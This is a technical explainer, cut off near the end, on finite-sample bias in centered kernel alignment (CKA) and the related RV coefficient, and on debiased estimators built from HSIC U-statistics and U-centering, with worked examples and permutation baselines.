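# Finite-sample bias, debiased estimation and significance testing for centered kernel alignment (CKA)

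## What CKA computes and what it means for the estimate to be biased

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similarly two systems represent the same set of inputs, such as photographs or sentences. The systems can be two neural networks, two layers of one network, two brain regions, or a network and a brain region. In the most common version, a score of 1 means that the two systems arrange the inputs in the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall size, and a score of 0 means that no feature of one system is linearly correlated with any feature of the other. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes CKA as the de facto standard in machine learning for comparing layers and architectures. Neuroscientists use it to compare animals with each other and with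 models.

The usual way of computing CKA gives values that are too high when there are few inputs and many features. Two unrelated data sets can then score close to 1. Statisticians described this problem in an older score long before deep learning researchers adopted CKA.

### From features to a Gram matrix

A researcher shows n inputs, such as photographs, to a system and records p features for each. A feature is one measured coordinate, such as a network unit, a neuron or a voxel (a small cube of brain tissue in a scan). The measurements form a matrix X with n rows and p columns, called a representation. Showing the same inputs to a second system and recording q features gives a matrix Y with n rows and q columns. Each row of X corresponds to the same row of Y because both come from the same input. The columns have no such correspondence, since nothing connects unit 5 of a network with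 electrode 5 in a monkey's visual cortex, and p and q usually differ.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which brought CKA into deep learning, gets around the mismatch by comparing inputs with each other inside each system, then comparing the two systems. For the first system, the comparisons between inputs form the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ, an n by n table. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of inputs i and j, found by multiplying their values feature by feature and adding the results. The second system has its own table, L = YYᵀ. Both tables are n by n whatever p and q are, so they can be compared entry by entry.

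Suppose a system has a single feature, with values 1, 1 and −2 for two photographs of dogs and one of a truck. Its Gram matrix has a 1 for the pair of dogs and a −2 for each pairing of a dog with the truck. The matrix shows that the system treats the dogs as alike and the truck as different, but not which feature was responsible.

CKA is "centered" because it subtracts each feature's mean over the inputs before making the comparison. (The dog and truck values above already have mean zero.) In matrix form, this means multiplying K on both sides by the centering matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. The result, HKH, is the Gram matrix of the centered features, and each of its rows and columns sums to zero.

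The score is not much use without centering. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, wanted a score that would predict which similarity function suits a classifier. In their toy example, every data point sits at one of two spots and each spot has its own label, so position and label carry the same information and the score should be 1. The uncentered score is 0.71 when the points are split evenly between the spots, while the centered score is 1 for any split. On the Splice benchmark, the centered score correlated at 0.95 with the accuracy of the resulting classifiers, while the uncentered score correlated at −0.45.

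### HSIC and CKA

CKA rests on a quantity with a forbidding name, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Suppose for a moment that the supply of inputs is unlimited. Draw two of them, u and u′, independently of each other. Write k̄(u, u′) for their centered similarity in the first system and l̄(u, u′) for their centered similarity in the second. The population HSIC is the mean product of the two:

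HSIC = E[ k̄(u, u′) · l̄(u, u′) ]

where E stands for the average over all such draws. If both systems place the two inputs on the same side of the average, the product is positive. If both place them on opposite sides, the product of two negative numbers is positive again. When the systems have no relation, positive and negative products cancel and the mean is zero. With the inner product as the measure of similarity, HSIC also equals the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of one system and every feature of the other, so it cannot fall below zero.

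Nobody has unlimited inputs. The usual estimate puts the sample Gram matrices straight into the formula:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here we can compute it by multiplying the two centered Gram matrices cell by cell and adding up all n² products, including those from the diagonal cells. The result is the plug-in estimate.

HSIC grows if one merely doubles all the features, so its size means little by itself. CKA removes the units by dividing by each system's HSIC with itself:

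CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

The ratio is the population CKA when all three HSIC terms are population values, and it is the value one would get from unlimited inputs of the same kind. When the terms are plug-in values, the ratio is the plug-in CKA, which much of the literature calls biased CKA. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, explains that if each centered Gram matrix is written out as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. He also shows that representational similarity analysis, a method neuroscientists use to compare tables of distances, gives the same number when it uses squared Euclidean distances, a centering step and the cosine.

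Suppose a second system has one feature, with values 2, 1 and −3 for the same three photographs of two dogs and a truck. The cell-by-cell products of the two Gram matrices add up to 81 and the denominator is 84, so CKA is 0.96. A third system, with values 1, −1 and 0, separates the two dogs and puts the truck halfway between them. Its CKA with the first system is 0. With one feature on each side, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient.

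Rotating a representation or reordering its features leaves CKA unchanged because both preserve every inner product. Rescaling all features by a common factor also leaves it unchanged because the factor cancels in the ratio.

On centered data, CKA with the inner product (linear CKA) has the same formula as the RV coefficient, so any result proved about RV also holds for linear CKA. *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods* (Robert and Escoufier, 1976) presented RV as a measure of similarity between two configurations of the same n individuals.

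Any kernel, meaning a function that returns a valid similarity for two inputs, can replace the inner product. The popular alternative is the Gaussian kernel, which gives more weight to small distances than to large ones and has a bandwidth σ that sets what counts as small. It can pick up nonlinear relations that the inner product misses. Kornblith and colleagues found similar results with both kernels in most of their experiments. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) gives a reason for this similarity when the bandwidth is large, which is that replacing a linear Gram matrix with a Gaussian one changes CKA by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/σ².

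### Bias and variance

Population CKA is the quantity we want to know. Plug-in CKA is an estimator, a procedure for guessing that quantity from n inputs. The example of a coin shows how an estimator can go wrong.

Suppose we define a coin's unfairness as the distance between its probability of heads and one half, so the population value for a fair coin is 0. The obvious estimator is how far the share of heads in ten flips is from one half. A fair coin gives exactly five heads about one time in four. Otherwise the estimate is positive, and no negative estimates offset it. Over many sets of ten flips, the estimates average 0.12. The estimator's bias is the difference between that average and the true value. Its variance measures how widely individual estimates scatter around their own average. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.10 here.

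Averaging reports from many people reduces the scatter but not the bias. If ten thousand people each flip the coin ten times, the scatter in their average almost disappears, but the average is 0.12, which is still wrong. More flips per person reduce the bias, which drops to about 0.013 with 1,000 flips each. An estimator's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, which for ten flips is 0.015 plus 0.010. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) start their analysis of similarity scores from this decomposition and remark that earlier work had studied the bias of such scores much more than the variance.

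Like the coin score, plug-in CKA cannot go below zero to offset its overestimates. It does approach the population value as n grows, which makes it a consistent estimator. Cortes and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the gap is at most of order 1/√n. But a consistent estimator can still be far off at the one or two hundred inputs that an experiment can include.

HSIC has an unbiased estimator, but Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has none. What researchers call debiased CKA is a ratio built from unbiased estimates of HSIC, so it still has some bias.

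In the definitions above, only the inputs are sampled. Chun and colleagues point out that the neurons in a brain recording are also a sample, drawn from a much larger, unobserved matrix. The missing neurons cause a separate bias that lowers the debiased score.

### How much similarity, and whether there is any

Estimating how unfair a coin is differs from testing whether it is unfair at all. People who use CKA often confuse estimation with testing and take a high score as proof that a relation exists.

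Josse and Holmes (2016) survey scores of this family in *Measuring multivariate association and beyond* and warn that a high RV value need not be significant. They add that most real data sets pass a significance test, so passing one is little evidence that the relation is strong or interesting. With enough inputs, a test can detect a population CKA of 0.02 beyond reasonable doubt, but with few inputs, unrelated representations can have a plug-in score of 0.9.

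To test for a relation, we need to know what scores to expect when there is none. We can find out by keeping X fixed and shuffling the rows of Y, so that the first system's response to a dog might be paired with the second system's response to a teapot. This destroys only the pairing, since Y keeps the same rows and the same correlations among its features. The shuffle reorders the cells of L without changing their values, so the numerator of plug-in CKA changes but the denominator doesn't. The rows and columns of L must move together, because scrambling its cells one by one would produce a table that no set of inputs could have generated.

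With only three photographs, we can check every possible pairing by hand. The second system's values 2, 1 and −3 can be ordered in six ways. Two of the orders give a CKA of 0.96, two give 0.43 and two give 0.11. Random pairing with three inputs and one feature per system therefore scores 0.5 on average, even though the scale starts at 0. The true pairing scored 0.96, but so do a third of all possible pairings.

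The null baseline is the average score under shuffling. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calls a similarity score uninterpretable without a baseline, which is hard to dispute for plug-in CKA.

The bias can be worse at realistic sizes than in the three-input example. Suppose two systems each respond to 100 inputs with 1,000 features of pure random noise, generated separately. The population CKA is 0, but the plug-in CKA is about 0.91 because of the shape of the two matrices, not because the representations are nearly identical. The 0.91 comes from an approximation for the RV coefficient that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote from the earlier statistical literature. Josse and Holmes's formula for the average over all shuffles gives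 the same value.

Real features correlate with one another more than noise does, which lowers the baseline by an amount that depends on the data. But having more features than inputs is common. Murphy and colleagues note that it is typical of brain recordings, where each additional stimulus takes scanner time. It also happens where inputs are easy to obtain. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on identifying which language model another was derived from, describes an existing method for this task, REEF, that computes CKA from 200 inputs. Layers of large language models commonly have several thousand features.

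## Why unrelated data with many features look similar (1995 to 2009)

The RV coefficient equals linear CKA on centered data. In 1995, Kazi-Aoual and colleagues used algebra to derive its average over all possible shuffles of the inputs. Trying every shuffle is impractical for all but tiny data sets, since 15 inputs already have more than a trillion orders. The result, which Josse and Holmes describe in their survey, explains why unrelated data sets can have a very high RV.

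Researchers in bioinformatics ran into the same problem independently. In 2009, Smilde, Kiers and colleagues, in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data*, set out to bring scores of this kind to functional genomics, where a study may measure the activity of thousands of genes (the features) in a few dozen tissue samples (the inputs). According to Yao, Zhang and Zou (2020), in *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations*, the problem appeared in a study of gene activity. RV was high in almost every comparison, especially when the features far outnumbered the samples, so it was little help in telling pairs of data sets apart.

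One of the data sets in Josse and Holmes's survey has 43 brain tumors, each with 356 measurements of gene activity and 76 of changes to the DNA. If all these features were independent noise, the RV between the two sets of measurements would still be about 0.75.

### How the diagonal produces a high score

Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is an input's similarity with itself. It is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, whereas off-diagonal entries are sums of products and can have either sign.

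Suppose a system has p features, and every value is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of K is a sum of p squares that average 1, so it is close to p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products that average 0. These products mostly cancel, leaving a sum with a typical size of √p. With 10,000 features, the diagonal entries are near 10,000 and the others are around 100 in size, so K is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix.

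L is also close to a multiple of the identity, even though it comes from different noise. CKA ignores scale, so two near-multiples of the identity score close to 1. The systems have only one thing in common: in both, a photograph of a dog is more similar to itself than to a photograph of a truck, which would be true whatever they had recorded.

The number of inputs matters because the diagonal has only n cells, while the rest of the matrix has n(n − 1). The squared diagonal entries add up to roughly np² and the squared off-diagonal entries to roughly n²p, so the diagonal sum is larger when there are more features than inputs (p > n) and smaller when there are fewer. Centering barely changes this, since it only multiplies the average diagonal entry by (n − 1)/n.

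Gröger and colleagues derive the inflation from the covariances between features. The sample covariance between two unrelated features of variance 1 is zero on average, but its square averages 1/(n − 1). The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of these squares over all pq pairs of features, so positive and negative covariances cannot cancel. With n = 100 inputs and p = q = 1,000 features per system, each square averages only about 0.01, but the million squares add up to about 10,000.

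### The expected score for independent features

We can turn this into a formula by averaging the numerator and the denominator of CKA separately. K averages p times the identity and L averages q times the identity, so the sum of products tr(KHLH) averages pq(n − 1). For Gaussian features, the squared entries of HKH add up to (n − 1)p(n + p) on average, and those of HLH to (n − 1)q(n + q). Dividing the first average by the square root of the product of the other two gives

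expected plug-in CKA ≈ √[ p/(n + p) · q/(n + q) ]

This formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but the difference is small at realistic sizes. Yao and colleagues quote a version from Smilde and colleagues that has n + 1 in place of n because it applies to uncentered features. Each factor, p/(n + p) or q/(n + q), is roughly the fraction of the sum of squared entries in one Gram matrix that comes from the diagonal.

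The table gives the expected score for unrelated noise. Its rows and columns show how many features each system has per input.

| First system ↓ / second system → | 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Unrelated data score near 1 only when both matrices have many features. Murphy and colleagues compared a fixed random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had 10 to 250,000 features. By the formula, plug-in CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range and then levels off, because the fixed matrix contributes a factor of √0.5 regardless of how many features the other has.

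Gröger and colleagues summarize the inflation as proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features. This holds when d is well below n. As d increases further, the denominator also grows, and the score levels off below 1.

### The exact mean over all shuffles

The formula for noise assumes a particular kind of data. Kazi-Aoual and colleagues' result does not, and it is exact. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, restate it for CKA. Write K̄ for HKH and L̄ for HLH, and ‖K̄‖ for the square root of the sum of K̄'s squared entries. The result uses the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio:

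PR_K = (tr K̄)² / ‖K̄‖²

The eigenvalues of K̄ measure how much the inputs spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their sum is tr K̄, and the sum of their squares is ‖K̄‖². If the inputs spread equally along r directions and not along the others, PR_K is r. If one direction dominates, PR_K is close to 1. PR_K cannot exceed the smaller of the number of features and n − 1.

The mean of plug-in CKA over all shuffles, which is the null baseline, is

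√( PR_K · PR_L ) / (n − 1)

Shuffling the second system's inputs leaves the denominator of CKA unchanged, so the proof only requires averaging L̄ over all shuffles and substituting the average into the numerator.

Shuffling can carry any input to any position, so the n diagonal cells of the averaged matrix are all equal, and so are its off-diagonal cells. The diagonal still adds up to tr L̄, which makes each diagonal cell tr L̄ / n. Each row still adds up to zero, so its other n − 1 cells must add up to −tr L̄ / n. Only one matrix has these properties:

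average of L̄ = [ tr L̄ / (n − 1) ] · H

The cell-by-cell products of K̄ and H add up to tr K̄ because K̄ is centered. The numerator therefore averages tr K̄ · tr L̄ / (n − 1), and dividing by ‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖ gives the formula.

With three photographs and one feature per system, both effective dimensions are 1 and the baseline is 1/2, the same value we found by listing all six orders. The proof assumes only that the rows of the centered matrices sum to zero, so the result holds for skewed data and for any kernel.

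*Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) models the absence of a relation with random rotations instead of shuffles, because shuffling treats all inputs as interchangeable. That assumption fails when inputs carry different weights, as towns might in a study that weights them by population. When the weights are equal, both methods give the same mean, because H is the only centered matrix, up to scale, that no rotation of centered data can change. The paper also explains why the distribution of chance RV values is often lopsided. Its skewness, a measure of how much longer one tail is than the other, is proportional to the product of the skewnesses of the two sets of eigenvalues. When both data sets have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, chance scores far above the baseline are more common than scores far below it.

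### Effective dimension and the number of features

If both systems have an effective dimension of 20, the baseline is 0.02 with 1,000 inputs and 0.41 with 50. The formula does not include the number of features. If we add nine exact copies of every feature to a representation, it has ten times as many features, but each entry of its Gram matrix grows tenfold, so its effective dimension and baseline do not change.

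The formula for independent noise is a special case. When Gaussian features correlate with one another or differ in variance, the same averaging gives

expected plug-in CKA ≈ √[ D_X/(n + D_X) · D_Y/(n + D_Y) ]

where D_X and D_Y are the values that the two effective dimensions approach as the number of inputs grows. For independent features of equal variance, D_X is just p. Two network layers with 4,096 features each and a D of 20 have a baseline of about 0.09 with 200 inputs. If their features were independent, it would be 0.95.

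The measured effective dimension also depends on the number of inputs, n, and is about (n − 1)D/(n + D). Data with a D of 20 have a measured effective dimension of 19.6 with 1,000 inputs but only 14 with 50. Cutting the inputs from 1,000 to 50 would therefore raise the baseline from 0.02 to 0.29, rather than to the 0.41 it would reach if the measured effective dimension stayed at 20.

Preprocessing can matter more than either number. If a system has 1,000 independent features with variance 1, adding one feature with variance 1,000 lowers D from 1,000 to about 4, because the new feature holds half the total variance. If both systems change this way, the baseline with 100 inputs drops from 0.91 to 0.04. Rescaling every feature to variance 1, a routine step in many analyses, brings it back to 0.91. This sensitivity is one good reason to follow Josse and Holmes, who insist that nobody should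 read an RV value without knowing how the analyst preprocessed the data.

With a Gaussian kernel, the baseline can be high even for a single feature. If the bandwidth is much smaller than the typical distance between inputs, each input has a similarity of 1 with itself and nearly 0 with all the others. The Gram matrix is then close to the identity, and its effective dimension is close to n − 1. If both systems use such a kernel, the baseline is close to 1.

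### Inflation when the similarity is real

It would be convenient if the inflation affected only unrelated data, since a test could then screen those out and leave the other scores alone. Gröger and colleagues prove that it doesn't, using a model in which two systems share part of their signal. For each input, draw three independent vectors u, v and w, each with d independent Gaussian features of variance 1. The responses of the two systems are

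x = √ρ · u + √(1 − ρ) · v

y = √ρ · u + √(1 − ρ) · w

Both contain u, and each has its own noise, v or w. ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much they share, and the population CKA is ρ². Gröger and colleagues show that if the number of inputs stays fixed while d grows without limit, plug-in CKA approaches 1 for any ρ.

Their theorem covers only the limit, but we can get the values on the way there by averaging the numerator and denominator as before. The numerator now averages (n − 1)d(d + ρ²n) and the denominator is the same as for unrelated noise, which gives

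expected plug-in CKA ≈ (d + ρ²n) / (d + n)

This is a weighted average of the population CKA, with weight n/(n + d), and 1, with weight d/(n + d). The weight on 1 is also the baseline CKA for unrelated noise. With as many features as inputs, a population CKA of 0.25 comes out as 0.625.

The inflation also compresses the range of scores. With eight times as many features as inputs, population values from 0 to 1 have expected scores between 0.89 and 1. A population value of 0.25 has an expected score of 0.92, and a value of 0.50 has one of 0.94, a difference that is easy to dismiss as negligible. Josse and Holmes describe a simulation by Smilde and colleagues with the same pattern, in which RV rose only from 0.85 to 0.99 as the correlation between two simulated data sets rose from zero to its maximum.

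The bias can also rank an unrelated pair of systems above a related pair. Two systems with a population CKA of 0.25 score 0.625 on average if each has as many features as inputs, while two unrelated systems score 0.67 if each has twice as many features as inputs.

### Deleting the diagonals

Since the diagonals cause the trouble, Smilde and colleagues proposed deleting them. Their modified RV coefficient sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and computes the cosine from the remaining cells:

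RV₂ = tr(K₀L₀) / √( tr(K₀²) · tr(L₀²) )

where K₀ is K without its diagonal and L₀ is L without its own. The score can be negative, which gives chance a way to err in both directions. In simulations with 20 inputs and 100 features on each side, where the formula for noise predicts a plain RV of 0.83, unrelated data had modified values around 0. When Smilde and colleagues increased the correlation step by step, the modified score used the whole range from 0 to 1. The shared-signal model agrees with them. If the features have a mean of exactly zero and need no centering, the ratio of averages for the modified score is ρ², so a true 0.25 comes out near 0.25. Murphy and colleagues found that it also stayed near zero in their comparison of random matrices, all the way to 250,000 features.

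Yao and colleagues write that this solves the problem of high dimension. Josse and Holmes report an objection from later work, that the modified RV is still biased when there is no relation. We can see why by looking at what centering does to the cells that remain. Each row still has to add up to zero and its diagonal entry is positive, so the other entries in the row must be slightly negative on average. This happens in both systems, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. Over all shuffles, the numerator of the modified RV averages

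tr K̄ · tr L̄ / [ n(n − 1) ]

which is 1/n of what it was with the diagonals in place. The remainder is small for 1,024 inputs. It is less small for 20 inputs and 100 independent features per system, where the modified RV of centered noise is about 0.22. The values near 0 in Smilde and colleagues' simulation fit data with a known mean of zero, which do not need centering.

The remainder grows with the number of features. For independent features, with p on each side, the expected value after centering is about p/(n² − 2n + p + 2), which becomes large once p approaches n². With 100 inputs and 1,000 features it is 0.09, compared with 0.91 when the diagonal is kept. With 20 tissue samples and 10,000 independent genes, it is 0.97. Real genes are far from independent, so their effective dimension is much lower and the bias is smaller. Still, deleting the diagonal is a poor correction for centered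 data when there are very few inputs. The unbiased HSIC estimator used in debiased CKA removes this remainder too.

Like RV, the modified RV also fails to detect nonlinear relations. Yao and colleagues generated two random 1,000 × 1,000 matrices and replaced a growing share of the second matrix's entries with entries copied from the first. The modified RV rose as that share grew. When they inserted the squares of those entries instead, it did not detect the relation.

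### Adjusting each correlation

Mayer (2011), in *Exploratory Analysis of Multiple Omics Datasets Using the Adjusted RV Coefficient*, corrects the features instead of the Gram matrices. If every feature has variance 1, the numerator of RV is proportional to the sum of the squared correlations r² between each feature of one system and each feature of the other. Mayer replaces every r² with the adjusted version that statisticians use in regression:

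r²_adj = 1 − [ (n − 1)/(n − 2) ] · (1 − r²)

A single feature has an effective dimension of 1, so the permutation formula gives an average r² of exactly 1/(n − 1) between two features over all shuffles. The adjustment changes this average to exactly 0. With 20 inputs, an r² of 0.053 becomes 0 and an r² of 0.30 becomes 0.26. In the denominator, the same adjustment applies to the correlations among each system's features.

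The adjusted RV is therefore unbiased for independent data sets, with no bias left over from centering. Josse and Holmes report that it also had a smaller average squared error than the modified RV in Mayer's simulations, measured against the population value. They highlight this comparison because very few papers on such scores refer to a population value. The adjusted RV is still a ratio, so it can be biased when the data sets are related. Mayer also derived it only for features rescaled to variance 1, which excludes studies where differences in variance are part of the comparison.

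Mayer used the score to compare 19 data sets from one systems biology experiment. Clustering the data sets by their 171 pairwise values produced biologically meaningful groups. Such a comparison needs a corrected score, because clustering with the plain RV could group data sets together just for having a high effective dimension.

Mayer also reports that tests based on the adjusted RV often have more power to detect real relations than tests based on earlier versions. In a permutation test, however, the adjusted RV has no advantage over the plain RV, because the two give identical results, as Josse and Holmes point out. Shuffling doesn't change either denominator, and the adjusted numerator rises exactly when the plain one does, so both scores rank the shuffles in the same order and give the same p-value. The adjustment still makes the score easier to interpret.

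Papers that report an adjusted RV should say which version they used, because the name covers more than one. The R function documented in *RV {MatrixCorrelation}* by Liland and Leutner offers two, with Mayer's as the default. *Another look at matrix correlations* (2019) gives a different correction, which splits each matrix into three parts that do not depend on its trace (the sum of its diagonal) and computes correlations from those parts. In the paper's simulations, this removed both the inflation and the dependence on the number of inputs.

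*High-dimensional inference on covariance structures via the extended cross-data-matrix methodology* (2015) proves that, under a regularity condition on the data, one can recover the population value even when the features vastly outnumber the inputs, a question these simulations leave open. It replaces all three terms of the RV ratio with estimates designed for high-dimensional data. The error of the resulting score shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the numbers of features and inputs grow, and as fast as 1/n when the two data sets have no linear relation.

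## Removing the bias from HSIC (2005 to 2014)

Machine learning researchers found the same bias in estimates of HSIC. Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two variables are independent. They also gave a plug-in estimate and showed that its bias is of order 1/n, so doubling the number of inputs roughly halves it. Song, Smola and colleagues derived an unbiased estimate in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007). They used HSIC to score candidate sets of features against the labels, so that they could pick the few features that best predict a label, such as whether a patient has cancer.

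The bias of the plug-in HSIC estimate shrinks roughly as 1/n when inputs are added to a fixed set of features, but its size also depends on the number of features. With the inner product as the kernel, 100 inputs and a single feature of variance 1 on each side, unrelated data have an average plug-in HSIC of only 0.01. With 1,000 such independent features on each side, the average is about 10,000, which is the sum of squared covariances in the argument of Gröger and colleagues. *Beyond Trees* (2018) calls the plug-in estimate nearly unbiased, which is fair because it compares one variable with one other variable. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) keeps the plug-in estimate because the bias does not matter for that paper's purposes.

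### Where the bias comes from

Population HSIC is the average product of two centered similarities. If we write out the centering and multiply, we get an expression in the original similarities k and l:

HSIC = E[ k(u, u′) · l(u, u′) ] − 2 E[ k(u, u′) · l(u, u″) ] + E[ k(u, u′) ] · E[ l(u″, u‴) ]

where u, u′, u″ and u‴ are inputs drawn independently. In the leading term, both systems compare the same two photographs. In the middle term, the two comparisons share one photograph, so it takes three. The last term multiplies two separate averages and takes four.

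Chun and colleagues expand the plug-in estimate in the same way:

(1/n²) Σ K_ij L_ij − (2/n³) Σ K_ij L_is + (1/n⁴) Σ K_ij L_st

Each index runs over all n inputs. (This version divides by n² instead of (n − 1)², but the difference cancels in CKA.) The sums have the same form as the population formula, except that two indices can refer to the same input, whereas the population formula requires independent draws.

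With 100 inputs, the indices repeat in 1% of the terms of the two-index sum, 3% of the three-index sum and 6% of the four-index sum. Chun and colleagues work out the damage for the two-index sum. Its average exceeds the value it should have by

(1/n) · ( E[ k(u, u) · l(u, u) ] − E[ k(u, u′) · l(u, u′) ] )

The bracket compares the typical product for an input paired with itself to the typical product for two different inputs. If each system again has 1,000 features of pure noise, an input's similarity with itself is about 1,000 in each system, so its product is about a million, while the products for different inputs average zero. Only 100 of the 10,000 terms have i = j, but they raise the average from 0 to 10,000. Repeated indices in the other two sums reduce the total only slightly, to 9,900.

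The denominator of CKA is also biased upward. Each system's HSIC with itself should be 1,000 here, but the plug-in estimate, with its usual divisor of (n − 1)², averages about 11,100. With the same divisor, the numerator averages about 10,100 instead of 0. Their ratio is 0.91, the CKA value given earlier for unrelated noise.

### Averaging over distinct inputs

Leaving out every term in which an index repeats, and dividing by the number of terms that remain, removes the bias. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic (U for unbiased), and Chun and colleagues credit the idea to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. An average that keeps the repeats is a V-statistic. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) describes the plug-in estimate of HSIC as a V-statistic and Song and colleagues' estimate as a U-statistic of degree 4, meaning that it needs up to four inputs at a time.

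A coin example shows why this works. Suppose we count heads as +1 and tails as −1, and want to estimate the square of the coin's long-run average, which is 0 for a fair coin. Squaring the average of ten flips gives 0.1 on average, which is too high. That square is the average of 100 products, one for each ordered pair of flips, including each flip paired with itself. The ten products of a flip with itself always equal 1. Averaging only the other 90 gives 0 on average for a fair coin.

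For HSIC, the direct approach would be slow. With 1,000 inputs there are nearly a trillion ways to choose four different ones in order. Song and colleagues avoid this by computing the full sums, which are cheap, and subtracting the repeats. Let K₀ and L₀ be the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, which removes every term where an input meets itself inside one matrix. The sums over distinct inputs are then

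- two inputs: tr(K₀L₀)
- three inputs: 1ᵀK₀L₀1 − tr(K₀L₀)
- four inputs: (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1) − 4 · 1ᵀK₀L₀1 + 2 tr(K₀L₀)

Here tr(K₀L₀) is the sum of the cell-by-cell products of K₀ and L₀, and 1ᵀK₀1 is the sum of all entries of K₀. The term 1ᵀK₀L₀1 is each input's row sum in K₀ times its row sum in L₀, added up over all inputs. The 4 appears because a pair from K₀ and a pair from L₀ can share an input in four ways. When the pairs share both inputs, subtracting all four subtracts their product twice instead of once, so the last term adds it back once.

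Dividing each sum by its number of terms and combining them with weights 1, −2 and 1 gives the estimator:

HSIC_u(K, L) = 1/(n(n − 3)) · [ tr(K₀L₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) · 1ᵀK₀L₀1 ]

The estimator's average over random samples of inputs is exactly the population HSIC, for any sample size of four or more and any kernel whose averages exist. It requires at least four inputs because the last term of the population formula involves four independent inputs. With only three, one would have to be repeated, and the factor n − 3 would be zero.

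*Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* points out that the formula takes no more computation than the plug-in. Deep learning papers usually cite the formula from the longer version that Song and colleagues published in 2012.

The unbiased estimate still varies from sample to sample. Song and colleagues prove that, for kernels with values between 0 and 1, an estimate from n inputs is within 8√(log(2/δ)/n) of the population HSIC with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% probability and 1,000 inputs, that margin is 0.49. HSIC cannot exceed 0.25 for such kernels, so the bound guarantees nothing useful with fewer than about 3,800 inputs. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound.

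Unbiasedness is useful when we average estimates. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* splits the inputs into blocks, computes the estimate in each block and averages the results. The average is still unbiased. Averaging plug-in estimates would keep the bias of a single small block, however many blocks we used.

### Centering after the diagonal is gone

Székely and Rizzo (2013) arrived at the same algebra from tables of distances. Their paper, *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, published in a journal in 2014, is about measuring how two data sets are related after accounting for a third. This involves subtracting one centered table from another. With ordinary centering, the difference is typically not the centered table of any set of points, so they needed a kind of centering under which it is.

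Their solution, U-centering, starts from a symmetric matrix A whose diagonal is zero. It leaves the diagonal at zero and replaces every other entry a_ij with

ã_ij = a_ij − (sum of row i)/(n − 2) − (sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

Ordinary centering has n, n and n² in place of these three divisors. The new ones take account of the missing diagonal, so that every row and column of the result sums to zero even though the diagonal is empty. Székely and Rizzo wrote this for distances, but the algebra works for any symmetric matrix with a zero diagonal, including K₀ and L₀. If K̃ and L̃ are the U-centered versions of those two, then

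HSIC_u(K, L) = 1/(n(n − 3)) · Σ K̃_ij L̃_ij

This is the same number that Song and colleagues' formula gives. To check it, note that L̃ has zero row sums, so the row, column and total corrections in K̃ contribute nothing to the sum of products. By symmetry, we can therefore center just one of the two matrices and get the same answer. Multiplying the four parts of K̃_ij by the entries of L₀ and adding up produces Song and colleagues' three terms. (Anyone checking this against Székely and Rizzo's own proof should know that its last lines misprint the term for the sum of all entries.)

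The factor n(n − 3) is twice the number of free entries in a U-centered matrix. A symmetric matrix with a zero diagonal has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, one for each pair of inputs. Requiring all n rows to sum to zero removes n of them and leaves n(n − 3)/2, each of which appears twice in the matrix. We divide a sample variance by n − 1 for the same reason. With three inputs, no free entries remain, so U-centering turns every matrix into zeros. Murphy and colleagues list the requirement as n > 2, which is enough for the centering, but the estimator needs n > 3 because it divides by n(n − 3).

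The modified RV coefficient centers the features and then deletes the diagonals of the Gram matrices, so their rows no longer sum to zero, which causes its remaining bias. U-centering avoids this by centering after the deletion. Centering the features beforehand doesn't change the result, because shifting a feature by a constant adds one amount per row and one per column to the Gram matrix, and U-centering removes both. Squared Euclidean distances give the same CKA as inner products, because the U-centered distances are −2 times the U-centered inner products and the factor cancels.

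### The range of debiased CKA

Debiased CKA puts HSIC_u in all three places of the CKA formula. The factor n(n − 3) cancels, leaving

debiased CKA = Σ K̃_ij L̃_ij / √( Σ K̃_ij² · Σ L̃_ij² )

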